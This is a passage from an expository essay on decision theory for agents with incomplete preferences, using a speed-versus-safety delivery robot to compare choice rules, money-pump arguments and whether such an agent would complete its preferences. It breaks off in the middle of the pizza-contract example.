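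Dembo and colleagues counted reversals, in which a subject chose allocation A in one round when B was affordable, and chose B in another round when A was affordable. In at least one of the two rounds, the unchosen allocation had to cost less than the full budget. The median subject had four reversals, and only 20 of the 154 subjects had none. Dembo and colleagues read the reversals as failures of completeness. They found fewer failures of transitivity alone, since only 25 subjects had longer cycles of choices that contained no reversal.

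A tie can't explain a reversal, because if the two allocations were equally good, the subject could have spent the spare budget on a slightly improved version of the one they passed over, which would have been better than the one they chose. Each reversal therefore includes a small-improvement test. But a careless click or a change of mind would look the same, and subjects couldn't answer "I can't compare these" because every round required an allocation. The count could also be too low, since someone with many unranked pairs might happen to choose consistently.

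The reversals were also small. Shrinking every budget by 3.6% would remove all of them for the median subject, and 13.4% would be enough for nine subjects in ten. If the reversals reflect gaps in the subjects' rankings, those gaps are mostly narrow, though dividing tokens among accounts is probably easier than choosing between a career in law and one in music.

A companion experiment with 168 people gave all three accounts a known one-in-three chance. The median was again four reversals, at a cost of 3.1%. If doubt about probabilities were the main cause of reversals, as in Bewley's model, known odds should have removed most of them. Knowing the odds made little difference, so either people are unsure what they want from a gamble or they make mistakes at about the same rate in both settings.

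Mistakes are a worse explanation for the evidence Cailloux and Destercke collect, because those answers change in predictable directions. In the beach study, support for the complete clean-up depended on how the experimenters asked. In another study, two groups chose between the same programmes against an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths, and their choices differed in the way the experimenters expected. Cailloux and Destercke count something as a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and when irrelevant details change, so by their definition these people had no preference between the options. Someone who defines preference as whatever a person picks in a direct choice could keep completeness, but would have to ignore the answers people give to other questions.

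None of this shows which of the designer's four answers is true of people. A person who hasn't worked out their trade-off and a person who has several acceptable ones may give the same inconsistent replies. One could let people say that two options are incomparable. Cailloux and Destercke mention that Deparis and colleagues have studied what people do when they are allowed to say this. Wang doubts that it would work on a large scale, because respondents would have to distinguish incommensurability from both indifference and uncertainty, and few people have had any practice at that.

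## How an agent can choose between options it does not rank

The robot must follow some policy to deliver its parcel, whether or not it ranks A against B. Decision theorists usually advise an agent to choose an option that it finds at least as good as every other. None of A, B, C and D meets that standard, because each scores lower than some other policy on speed or on safety. An agent with unranked pairs therefore needs a less demanding rule, and the candidate rules differ on whether the robot may choose C.

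### Maximal options and best options

The economist Amartya Sen called the usual advice optimising. He distinguished it from maximising, which means choosing a maximal option. An option is maximal if the agent prefers no other available option to it. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that an agent with incommensurable options can still maximise when it cannot optimise. For the robot, the maximal options are the undominated policies A, B and C.

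The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, for agents that are unsure of the probabilities. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* gives a general version, in which an agent may choose an option exactly when it is best on some admissible completion of the agent's preferences. For the robot, the completions are the weighted sums with a weight w on speed strictly between 0 and 1. (The weight cannot be 0 because A+ would then only tie with A, and a completion must keep the robot's preference for A+.) A's weighted sum is 2 + 8w, B's is 10 − 8w and C's is always 5. A is best when w is at least one half and B is best when w is at most one half, each with a score of at least 6. C is therefore at least one point below the best option at every weight, so E-admissibility allows only A and B.

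The robot prefers an even chance of A or B, with expected scores of (6, 6), to C. Any utility function that keeps this preference must put the average utility of A and B above that of C, so at least one of them beats C. A completion that rates each policy by its lower score breaks this condition, because C would win with 5 against 2 for both A and B.

Seamus Bradley considers it a drawback to exclude compromises like C. He wants to allow options that are "determinately second best", meaning close to the best on every admissible completion without being best on any. Suppose the designer thinks the right weight is either 0.1 or 0.9. C comes second at both, with 5 against 9.2 for the winner and 2.8 for the loser, and a cautious designer might well choose it. Over the full range of weights the case for C is weaker, because it falls to third place between 3/8 and 5/8. It never trails the best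 policy by more than 5 points, while A and B can each trail by almost 8. But a coin toss trails by less than 4, and if the robot can toss a coin, maximality excludes C too.

Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, thinks that maximality permits too many choices when preferences are not transitive. In his example, a teacher knows her pupils' marks only as ranges and counts one pupil as ahead of another in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap.

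| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher ranks Ann above Bob, who is behind her in maths and not clearly ahead in English. She ranks Bob and Carol as equal, because each is ahead in one subject, and she leaves Ann and Carol unranked. If she has one prize to give, under maximality she can give it to Carol, although Carol is tied with Bob, who ranks below Ann. Bradley's rule, strong maximality, also excludes any option that is tied, directly or through a chain of ties, with something worse than an available alternative, so only Ann can get the prize.

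Bradley proves that the two rules coincide when preferences are transitive, so strong maximality still allows the robot to choose A, B or C. The teacher example also depends on treating Bob and Carol as equal. If Bob had one more mark in English, the teacher would still have no reason to rank him above Carol. By the small-improvement test, the two are therefore unranked rather than equal, and strong maximality no longer excludes Carol.

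If the weights run only from 0.4 to 0.6, the robot prefers both A and B to C, and all three rules allow A and B.

### Staying put, picking and waiting

Each of these rules leaves the robot with more than one policy to choose from. Bewley added an assumption to his model that often determines which one it follows: an agent keeps what it has unless it prefers an alternative. A robot that already follows A stays with A when someone offers B or C, but switches to A+. A robot that follows D switches to C, the only policy on the menu that it prefers to D, and stays there. But if the only alternatives to D were A and B, it would keep driving with worn brakes. The rule makes the robot predictable, but the policy it ends up with depends heavily on the one it starts with.

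The robot could also pick at random. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking, which is taking one thing without a reason to prefer it to another. Buridan's ass, stuck between two identical bales of hay, should pick one by any method. Seamus Bradley argues that some ways of picking among unranked options are more rational than others, mainly because a pick can fit or clash with earlier choices. The method matters to the robot even if it has made no earlier choices. Picking among A, B and C with equal chances gives it expected scores of about 5.7 on each objective, while picking between only A and B in the same way gives it 6. The robot prefers the second lottery, so it should not pick at random from everything that maximality allows.

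Deferring the choice makes most sense when the robot is missing information. If the designer has an exact weight in mind, the robot should ask for it. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, note that in some leading models, gaps in a ranking are temporary and the wish to keep options open is a preference for flexibility. If the gap is permanent, waiting achieves nothing. Waiting is also a policy with its own scores. A robot that stays in the depot might score 0 on speed and 11 on safety. If no policy on the menu dominates those scores, as is the case here, maximality would let the robot stay there indefinitely.

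### When a coin decides what the robot gets

Choices under uncertainty raise a harder problem, which Caspar Hare described in 2010. Policy B+ is B with better sensors, and it scores (2, 11). A fair coin decides what the robot gets from each of two lotteries.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A (10, 2) | B (2, 10) | (6, 6) |
| Sweetened | B+ (2, 11) | A+ (11, 2) | (6.5, 6.5) |

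If the coin lands heads, the unsweetened lottery gives A and the sweetened lottery gives B+. If it lands tails, they give B and A+. The robot does not rank the two results in either case, so however the coin lands, it will not prefer the sweetened lottery's result. Yet the sweetened lottery has the higher expected score on both objectives. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, after Hare's version, in which items A and B are hidden in two boxes and the right-hand box also contains a dollar.

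Hare gives arguments on both sides but leans towards what he calls prospectism. Under this theory, an agent may take an action if and only if the action has the highest expected utility on some coherent completion of the agent's preferences. This extends the idea behind E-admissibility to uncertain outcomes. Every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so the sweetened lottery has the higher expected utility on all of them, and under prospectism the robot must take it.

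Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it conflicts with a principle they call Competitiveness. An action is competitive if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. Competitiveness permits an agent to take any competitive action, provided that the action doesn't affect how likely the states are. Both lotteries are competitive, so the robot may take either.

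Hare's main argument compares this two-box case with a one-box case. A coin decides whether the box holds A or B, and you can take it with or without a dollar. Obviously you should take the dollar. The chances of each result are the same as in the two-box case, so if only those chances matter, you must take the box with the dollar there too. Bales and colleagues reply that the dollar improves what you get in the one-box case however the coin lands, whereas with two boxes you may be giving up a B to get an A and a dollar.

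They add that the analogy fails if a die replaces the coin. Suppose the right-hand box holds A plus a dollar if the die lands on six and B plus a dollar otherwise, with the other item in the left-hand box. Prospectism now allows either box, although taking the dollar is still obviously right in a one-box game run with the same die. But this is less damaging than they suggest, because the boxes differ in how likely they are to contain each item, which gives the robot a reason to treat them differently that it lacked with the coin. In the robot's version, the right-hand box has expected scores of (3.5, 9.5) and the left-hand box about (8.7, 3.3).

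Hare also argues that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box and that you know of no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues answer with an example in which a charity offers vouchers for a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. A coin decides which voucher is in which box, and the right-hand box also has a dollar. On heads, the charity adds a suit to both boxes. You care most about getting a suit together with the casual voucher, and only the left-hand box can give you that. If you list the chance of each voucher, the chance of a suit and the dollar as separate reasons, the right-hand box comes out ahead, but you should plainly take the left because the value of the suit depends on which voucher comes with it.

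This is a good objection to counting up reasons in general, but it is weaker in the robot's case. The designer's speed and safety scores already include any such interactions, and each expected score is an average of the scores of whole policies.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also favour the sweetened lottery, assuming that rational preferences can be incomplete. They defend stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another when the first offers the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. The sweetened lottery meets this condition because it offers an even chance of A+ instead of A, and of B+ instead of B.

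One argument for allowing the robot to choose either lottery is that it would not prefer the sweetened result if it knew how the coin had landed, and it can defer to that better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson show that such deference can go wrong. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. Whichever way the coin landed, an informed robot would not be indifferent between the two results, but before the toss the robot should be indifferent between the gambles.

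Their positive argument runs as follows, with Z standing for a useless policy that scores (0, 0).

1. A is better than Z in every respect, so the robot should not care whether it gets A on heads and Z on tails or the other way round. The same is true of B and Z.
2. It follows that the robot should not care which way round it gets A and B. (The proof uses three equally likely states and swaps two prizes at a time. It assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets an agent ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome.)
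3. So the plain lottery is exactly as good as its reverse, which gives B on heads and A on tails.
4. The sweetened lottery gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails, so it beats the reversed lottery however the coin lands.
5. The robot should therefore prefer the sweetened lottery to the plain one.

The argument depends mostly on the first step, and a critic could say that this step comes close to assuming stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson answer that it applies only to prizes the agent can fully compare, a case nobody had disputed. Their answer seems right, because an agent that rejected this step would have to care which side of a fair coin brought it A instead of Z. The delivery robot satisfies the first step because expected scores do not depend on which side of the coin goes with which prize.

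### Negative Dominance

The coin toss between A and B creates a problem even without sweetening. The robot prefers the toss to C, although the toss can only give it A or B, and it prefers neither to C.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, states the principle that this preference violates. Negative Dominance requires that if an agent strictly prefers lottery f to lottery g, it strictly prefers some outcome of f to some outcome of g. The two outcomes need not occur in the same state of the world. The preference for the sweetened lottery satisfies Negative Dominance because the robot prefers A+ to A, even though these come up on different sides of the coin.

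In Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She cannot decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, or whether to trade two matchsticks for four marbles. She is also undecided when offered both trades at once. If a coin toss chose one of the trades for her, her expected gain would be one marble and one matchstick, so she would accept the toss if she went by expected gains. Lederman finds this bizarre in someone who doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake.

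He first responds by doubting that a lottery is always as good as its expected scores. An even chance of (10, 10) or (2, 2) has the same expected scores as an even chance of A or B, (6, 6), but it is a very different gamble. The expected scores leave out whether high speed comes with high or low safety.

However, he shows that the conflict still arises under a much weaker assumption, that the robot compares options by their expected scores when only one objective varies. The following version of his proof uses the robot's numbers.

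1. The robot is indifferent between C and an even chance of (−1, 5) or (11, 5), where only speed varies. It is also indifferent between C and an even chance of (5, −1) or (5, 11), where only safety varies.
2. By independence, it is indifferent between C and a lottery that gives each of these four results a one-in-four chance.
3. Now improve two of the results. Raise (−1, 5) to (−1, 11), and raise (5, −1) to (11, −1). By independence, the robot prefers the improved lottery to C.
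4. The improved lottery gives equal chances of (11, 5), (11, −1), (5, 11) and (−1, 11). In the first two only safety varies, and their average is (11, 2), which is A+. In the other two only speed varies, and their average is (2, 11), which is B+.
5. By independence again, the robot prefers an even chance of A+ or B+ to C. It prefers neither A+ nor B+ to C, so it violates Negative Dominance.

Narrowing the range of weights doesn't remove the conflict, which then arises with other policies. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the robot doesn't rank A or B against a policy that scores (5.5, 5.5), but it still prefers the coin toss to that policy. Lederman proves that the conflict arises for a wide class of preferences that allow some trade-offs between objectives.

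Lederman explores giving up independence and shows that a theory with Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance is consistent. In this theory, an agent uses expected scores only when it can rank all of a lottery's possible outcomes against one another. Step 2 then fails, because the robot is indifferent between C and each of the speed and safety gambles but not between C and a coin toss that decides which gamble it plays. The averaging in step 5 also fails, although either failure alone would avoid the contradiction. Lederman leaves open whether a better theory could avoid the failure in step 2.

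People have rejected independence before, usually because mixing in another lottery can change how safe a gamble is. As Lederman says, that reason doesn't seem to apply here, so these failures need a different justification. Giving up independence also means giving up the multi-utility representation as the previous sections used it, and Lederman has not found a simple utility formula to replace it.

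Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance instead. They imagine a choice between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holiday linearly could reasonably prefer the certain package because it offers more of both than the gamble does on average, even if they wouldn't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes alone.

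This seems the better response for a delivery robot, especially if it tosses the coin every morning and its scores add up. After ten weeks, there is about a 96% chance that the tosses have put it ahead of C in both total speed and total safety. A single irreversible choice has no such total, so Lederman's side of the argument is stronger there.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) go further in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. They argue that Negative Dominance, combined with a weak Pareto principle for lotteries and a few modest further assumptions, rules out many kinds of incomplete value. The Pareto principle favours a lottery that gives some individuals unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Their argument concerns what is good for people and morally better, so it applies to the robot only if the robot's objectives stand for people's interests.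 Someone who rejects Negative Dominance because of the salary example can also resist the argument.

### Whether choosing is already ranking

A simpler objection to all these rules is that if the robot follows A when it could have followed B, it has ranked A at least as high as B, so calling the pair unranked adds nothing to a description of its behaviour. Economists who study revealed preference often define preference this way, and by that definition an agent that always makes some choice has complete preferences.

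Richard Bradley replies that a choice shows only what the agent's preferences allow. If someone takes a banana when an apple is available, their preferences allow the banana, but we don't know whether they also allow the apple. He suggests telling a tie from an unranked pair by looking for a third option that beats only one of the two.

We can apply the small-improvement test to a robot's behaviour. Suppose we can see which policies the robot would sometimes follow from each menu. Offered A and B, it sometimes follows A and sometimes B. When we add A+, a slightly improved version of A, it never follows A again but still sometimes follows B. A robot that added its scores could also vary between A and B if their totals were equal, but with A+ on the menu it would always follow A+. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok developed a general theory of this kind in 2006, relaxing the usual consistency condition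 on choices to distinguish indecision from indifference.

The test works only with a suitable third option. On the ordinary menu of A, B, C and D, nothing beats A or B, so an observer using Bradley's method would conclude that the robot is indifferent between them. Bradley acknowledges that a sparse set of options can mislead in this way. An observer who cannot offer A+ may be unable to tell whether the robot is indifferent between A and B or does not rank them.

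A record of actual choices also doesn't show everything the robot might have chosen. If its designer told it to pick the fastest maximal policy, it would take A over B every time, and A+ when that was available. On these menus it would make the same choices as a robot with complete preferences and a weight of 0.6 on speed. An observer who saw only these choices couldn't tell the two robots apart. The designer could do so by reading the program, but people have no program to read.

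Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed an experiment to identify which choices under uncertainty are consistent with broad classes of complete preferences. They treat other choices as signs that a person cannot rank the options. Flexible models of complete preferences could not explain many of the choices that violated standard expected utility theory. People may randomise on purpose because they are indifferent, want to hedge or can't rank the options, and Halevy and colleagues find that all three play a part.

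Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that even aggregate data can sometimes rule out the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. Their model gives each alternative an upper and a lower utility, so some pairs can remain unranked, and they apply it to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio. The test requires an instrumental variable, roughly something that shifts the choices people face without changing what they want. Results of this kind depend on the model's assumptions, but they counter the claim that incomplete preferences could never make an observable difference.

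## Whether unranked options lead to losses over a sequence of choices

Suppose the robot is following A+, which scores (11, 2) on speed and safety, and someone offers B, which scores (2, 10), in exchange. The robot ranks neither above the other, so maximality allows the swap. The same person then offers A, which scores (10, 2), in exchange for B, and maximality allows that too. If the robot accepts both offers, it ends up with an option that is slower than A+ and no safer.

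Philosophers call a sequence like this a money pump because, in the usual version, the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Ruth Chang described this one in 1997. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. A souring is a slightly worse version of an option, as A is of A+. The pump works because an unranked pair can stay unranked when one option gets slightly worse. Gustafsson points out that without this feature, the difference between a gap and a tie would have no practical importance. An agent with complete preferences would be no more exploitable if we relabelled all its ties as gaps.

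### Forced losses and permitted losses

A money pump is forcing when rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. An agent that follows the majorities in Hájek and Rabinowicz's example faces a forcing money pump if it judges each offer separately, because it then has to accept every swap from W down to Z.

The money pump against the robot is non-forcing, meaning that the robot's preferences allow each swap but never require one. The robot loses only if it accepts both swaps. If it decided on each offer by tossing a fair coin, and a refusal ended the sequence, it would keep A+ half the time, stop at B a quarter of the time and finish with A a quarter of the time. Gustafsson concedes that a non-forcing pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the exploiter may end up having only traded B for A+.

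He thinks the permitted loss still counts against the agent. For the robot, his argument goes like this:

1. It is irrational to give up A+ and finish with A, if the robot knew from the start which offers were coming.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational. Agents act at particular moments, so a ban on the whole sequence that never banned a single choice could not guide them.
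3. Swapping B for A is not irrational. A+ is no longer available by then, so having passed it up is a sunk cost, and the robot does not prefer B to A.
4. The irrational choice must therefore be the first one, giving up A+ for B.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So giving up A+ for B is irrational even if the robot then keeps B.

The third step relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach.

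### A pump that exploits caution

If the argument is right, the robot should refuse the first swap as a precaution, although it doesn't prefer A+ to B. Refusing protects it from the first pump, but Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump exploits agents that take this precaution. For the robot, this second pump uses B+, which scores (2, 11), and one new policy, A−, which is A with worn tyres and scores (9, 2). The robot starts with A+ and knows about all four offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the sequence.

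| Offer | If the robot accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (10, 2) | goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A− (9, 2) | goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | B+ (2, 11) | goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B (2, 10) | keeps A+ (11, 2) |

The robot works backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 it might accept or refuse, because A+ and B are unranked. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with B, which is worse than B+, but not with anything it prefers to B+. So the precaution requires it to accept offer 3. At offer 2 it is then choosing between A− and B+, and it might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with A−, which is worse than A, but not with anything it prefers to A. So the robot must accept A at offer 1, although it could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers.

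This money pump is forcing. If small losses never lead the agent to rank the options, an exploiter could also chain copies of the pump together until the agent agreed to pay a large sum to be left alone.

The conclusion is strange, because the robot gives up speed to protect itself from its own later choices when it could just keep refusing. A robot that was certain it would refuse would seem to need no precaution. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain which tie-breaking rule it will follow, and replies that his argument uses no premise about what the agent expects to do. He thinks the objection has force only if it would be irrational for the agent to break its own rule later. Anyone who claims this must reject Separability, because the options at the later choice are the same with or without the rule.

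Wlodek Rabinowicz instead attacks the second step, with an example that fits the robot well. Suppose the designer is undecided between a weight on speed of 0.4 and one of 0.6. At 0.4 the robot should swap A+ for B, and at 0.6 it should swap B for A, but at neither weight should it swap A+ for A. So each swap is acceptable at one of the weights, but neither weight makes it acceptable to do both. Gustafsson replies that even if making both swaps is irrational, that never steers the agent away from making the second. This may be a fair complaint about a theory of rationality, but a designer can write a rule that prevents the robot from making the second swap after the first.

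Others reject Separability directly. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online discussion post, objects that the premise means agents have no memory. This is an overstatement, because an agent can satisfy Separability and still remember A+. The premise only denies that this memory is a reason to refuse A. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog essay, makes the better objection that updateless agents violate Separability. Such an agent keeps to the plan it judged best at the start, so its later choices depend on options that are no longer available.

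Separability looks like a weak premise when the agent is a machine. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and he thinks the likelihood of meeting a money pump is irrelevant to that question. But a designer wants to know whether the robot will lose speed or safety, and has no reason to care if a rule that prevents the loss takes account of a sunk cost.

### The cited theorems and the Caprice Rule

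Some writers on AI safety go further than Gustafsson and claim that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems they cite shows this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey state when an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, but they contain nothing about losses. Dutch book arguments do describe sets of bets that are sure to lose money, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that preferences have to be complete.

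Thornley seems right about the theorems, but his point does not refute the money pump argument for completeness, which is not a theorem and rests on premises that one can accept or reject. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity also relies on the money pump argument, because it assumes that completeness is already established.

Thornley answers the pump itself with the Caprice Rule, under which an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses one it likes less. The robot may still swap A+ for B, but it must then refuse A because it has turned down A+. It therefore finishes with A+ or B, and it preferred no available option to either.

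Thornley argues that the rule can't force the robot to act against its preferences at a later step, provided that the robot's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose the rule barred some option X because X is worse than A+, and left only Y, which the robot likes less than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A+. Every option available after the swap would then be worse than A+, and a robot that foresaw this would not have given up A+.

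The rule also blocks the Precaution Money Pump. A robot that refuses A at offer 1 can't accept A− at offer 2. If it refuses B+ at offer 3, it can't accept B at offer 4, so it keeps A+. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A+ or B+ and never to anything worse than A, so the precaution that led the robot to accept A without the rule now leads it to refuse.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a similar idea into a rule about whole plans. He was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that incomplete preferences make agents play strictly dominated strategies. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, extends strong maximality, which for transitive preferences like the robot's excludes only options that are worse than something available. At each step, the agent may follow any plan that meets two conditions:

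- The plan is strongly maximal among the plans the agent can still carry out.
- The agent had no plan available at an earlier step that it strictly preferred to this one.

In the first pump, the robot starts with three plans: keep A+, swap to B and stop, or swap to B and then to A. It prefers the first plan to the third, so it may follow either of the first two. If it swaps to B, both B and A are strongly maximal at the second step, but the second condition excludes A because the robot could have kept A+. The second condition only breaks ties among plans that already meet the first condition, so it never makes the robot choose an option it likes less than another that is still available.

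Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it. An agent is opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either, so it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. An invulnerable agent is both unexploitable and opportunistic. Petersen gives results for the three standard ways of choosing over time.

| Kind of chooser | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | picks an acceptable plan from where it stands, and may pick again at every step | invulnerable with Dynamic Strong Maximality, but under uncertainty only on one condition |
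| Sophisticated | predicts its later choices and works backwards from them | not always opportunistic with plain strong maximality; invulnerable with the dynamic rule, even without that condition |
| Resolute | picks a plan at the start and keeps to it | invulnerable by construction, because it never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start |

The proofs require only that the agent's weak preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference. This condition, known as Suzumura consistency, is weaker than transitivity.

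The negative result for sophisticated choosers is perhaps the most useful for a designer, because working backwards is the standard way to plan. It holds even if the agent handles unranked options by solving the problem once for each option it might take and then comparing the solutions. Petersen traces the failure to strong maximality's lack of a property called set expansion. If a rule with this property allows two options on a smaller menu, it allows both or neither on any larger menu that contains them. Bradley thinks a rule for incomplete preferences is right to lack this property, since adding A+ to a menu of A and B should exclude A but not B. An agent working backwards compares only the options available at each step, so where only A and B are left, the comparison gives it no reason to refuse A.

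In a decision tree that Gustafsson takes from Peter Hammond, the robot must first drive to one of two depots. The north depot offers A or B+, and the south depot offers A+ or B. Neither depot's two options are ranked against each other, so the robot might take A in the north, although A+ was available in the south, or B in the south, although B+ was available in the north. Choosing the depot carefully doesn't help, because both carry the same risk. Dynamic Strong Maximality rules out A in the north and B in the south, so the robot ends up with B+ or A+.

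### When chance plays a part

The condition on naive choosers is that the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Ordinary chance events, such as a bridge flooding, meet this condition because they don't depend on the robot's plans. The condition fails if a bridge keeper opens the bridge only for robots she expects to drive slowly across it. Petersen notes that a naive agent with complete preferences needs the same condition, so it is not specific to agents with unranked options.

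Uncertainty also exposes a weakness in the Caprice Rule. Suppose a fair coin decides which choice the robot faces. On heads the robot chooses between A+ and B, and on tails between A and B+, so it has four possible plans.

| On heads | On tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | A | (10.5, 2) |
| A+ | B+ | (6.5, 6.5) |
| B | A | (6, 6) |
| B | B+ | (2, 10.5) |

Taking B on heads and A on tails gives lower expected scores on both objectives than taking A+ on heads and B+ on tails. The Caprice Rule doesn't exclude the worse plan, because the robot hasn't turned down any options when the coin lands. Dynamic Strong Maximality compares whole plans, so it excludes the worse plan at the start. To benefit from this, the robot should decide before the toss what it will do in each case and keep to that decision. If it chose again after the toss, it could take B on heads, and it could equally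 have taken A on tails, because each of those choices belongs to some undominated plan.

Whether this is a real loss depends on the earlier dispute about coin tosses. Bales and colleagues would allow the worse plan, but a robot that followed it every morning would fall behind by about half a point a day on both speed and safety.

### What the rules demand

All of these rules require the robot to remember something from one choice to the next. Under the Caprice Rule, it must remember what it has turned down. This record can be short, because anything worse than A is also worse than A+, so a robot that has turned down both can forget A. A resolute robot has to remember only its plan, but it needs a model of the whole decision tree before it starts, and that model grows quickly with the number of choices. If the robot will get ten yes-or-no offers regardless of its answers, the sequence can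 end in 1,024 different ways.

No real robot knows every offer that is coming. If it swaps A+ for B, believing this is the last offer, and someone then offers A, it needs only to remember that it had A+ to avoid a loss. Petersen extends his rule to such cases by telling the agent never to pick something if it knew it could have had something better before.

Memory can't help a robot that keeps A instead of taking B and learns too late that B would have led to an offer of A+. An agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so Petersen attributes it to missing information rather than to the unranked pair. He leaves cases with both chance events and unforeseen offers for later work, although these are probably the usual cases for a robot on a street.

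Unexpected changes can also leave the robot with no option that the Caprice Rule permits. Suppose the robot has given up A+ for B, and B then becomes unavailable, so that only A and A− remain. Both are worse than A+, so the rule forbids both. The designer has to add a fallback, such as letting the robot take the best remaining option, here A.

A myopic robot judges each offer without memory or foresight. Petersen proves that under certainty even this robot cannot be exploited if it uses strong maximality and its preferences are Suzumura consistent. A series of offers could force it into a loss only if its preferences contained a cycle with at least one strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out.

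This protection is weak, however. Suppose that after A someone offers the robot a policy that scores (2, 9), then one that scores (9, 2), then (2, 8), then (8, 2), and so on down. Each new policy is unranked against the one before it. After sixteen swaps, counting from A+, the robot reaches (3, 2), which A, C and D all dominate. If the robot tosses a coin over each offer, it will refuse about half of them, but the other person can repeat each refused offer until the robot accepts. On average, 32 offers would be enough. With weights limited to between 0.4 and 0.6, the same series stops at (5, 2), which is still a large loss. Although this pump is non-forcing, a myopic robot that picks at random is almost certain to go through with it, given enough offers.

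Bewley's rule of keeping what one has unless one prefers the alternative would prevent this drift without any memory. The robot would refuse to trade A+ for B, and since it would only move to something it preferred, it could never end up with something worse than it started with. But if it held A and could reach A+ only through B, it would stay with A and miss the gain.

A single fixed weight also prevents the drift, because the robot then never accepts a swap that lowers its weighted sum. With a weight of 0.5 on speed, A+ totals 6.5 and B totals 6, so the robot keeps A+ without remembering or predicting anything. This is probably the best practical argument for giving a simple machine complete preferences. The argument is weaker for a machine that already plans ahead and keeps records, since it can avoid the losses while leaving A and B unranked. But its past choices restrict it. Once it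 has traded A+ for B, it must refuse every offer of A, and an observer who started watching then would conclude that it preferred B to A.

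## Whether such an agent would complete its own preferences

Under these rules, a robot that has traded A+ for B must refuse A from then on. If enough of its choices restrict it like this, it might end up acting as if it had one fixed exchange rate between speed and safety. It might also fill the gaps in its ranking deliberately, because it expects to do better with a complete one. Either would be a problem for a designer who left A and B unranked on purpose.

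Three separate claims are at issue:

- Some complete ranking keeps every preference the agent already has.
- The agent would do better, by its present preferences, if it adopted such a ranking.
- Training or self-modification would in fact lead it to adopt one.

The robot's preferences can be completed. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cites Bossert and Suzumura's result that preferences have a complete and transitive extension exactly when they are Suzumura consistent, which the robot's are. Any weight on speed strictly between 0 and 1 gives the robot a completion. Most of the dispute is about whether adopting one would be an improvement, and there is much less evidence about whether the robot would do so.

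### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth's 2019 essay "Why Subagents?" models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has its own complete ranking, and the agent makes a trade only if every member prefers the result. The robot's committee would have one member that ranks options by speed and another that ranks them by safety. Any trade between A and B is worse on one of these rankings, so the robot keeps what it has, as it would under Bewley's rule.

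Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Each trader maximises a utility function and refuses to trade at a loss, so nobody can drain money from the market. Yet no single utility function describes which trades the market will accept, because those depend on how earlier trades have distributed wealth among the traders. He concluded that an agent could be safe from exploitation without maximising one utility function, and that a committee might be a better general model of agents.

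Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth that the model left out contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members of such a committee can do better by making a deal that turns the committee into a single utility maximiser.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell cast themselves as two people who have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
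|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

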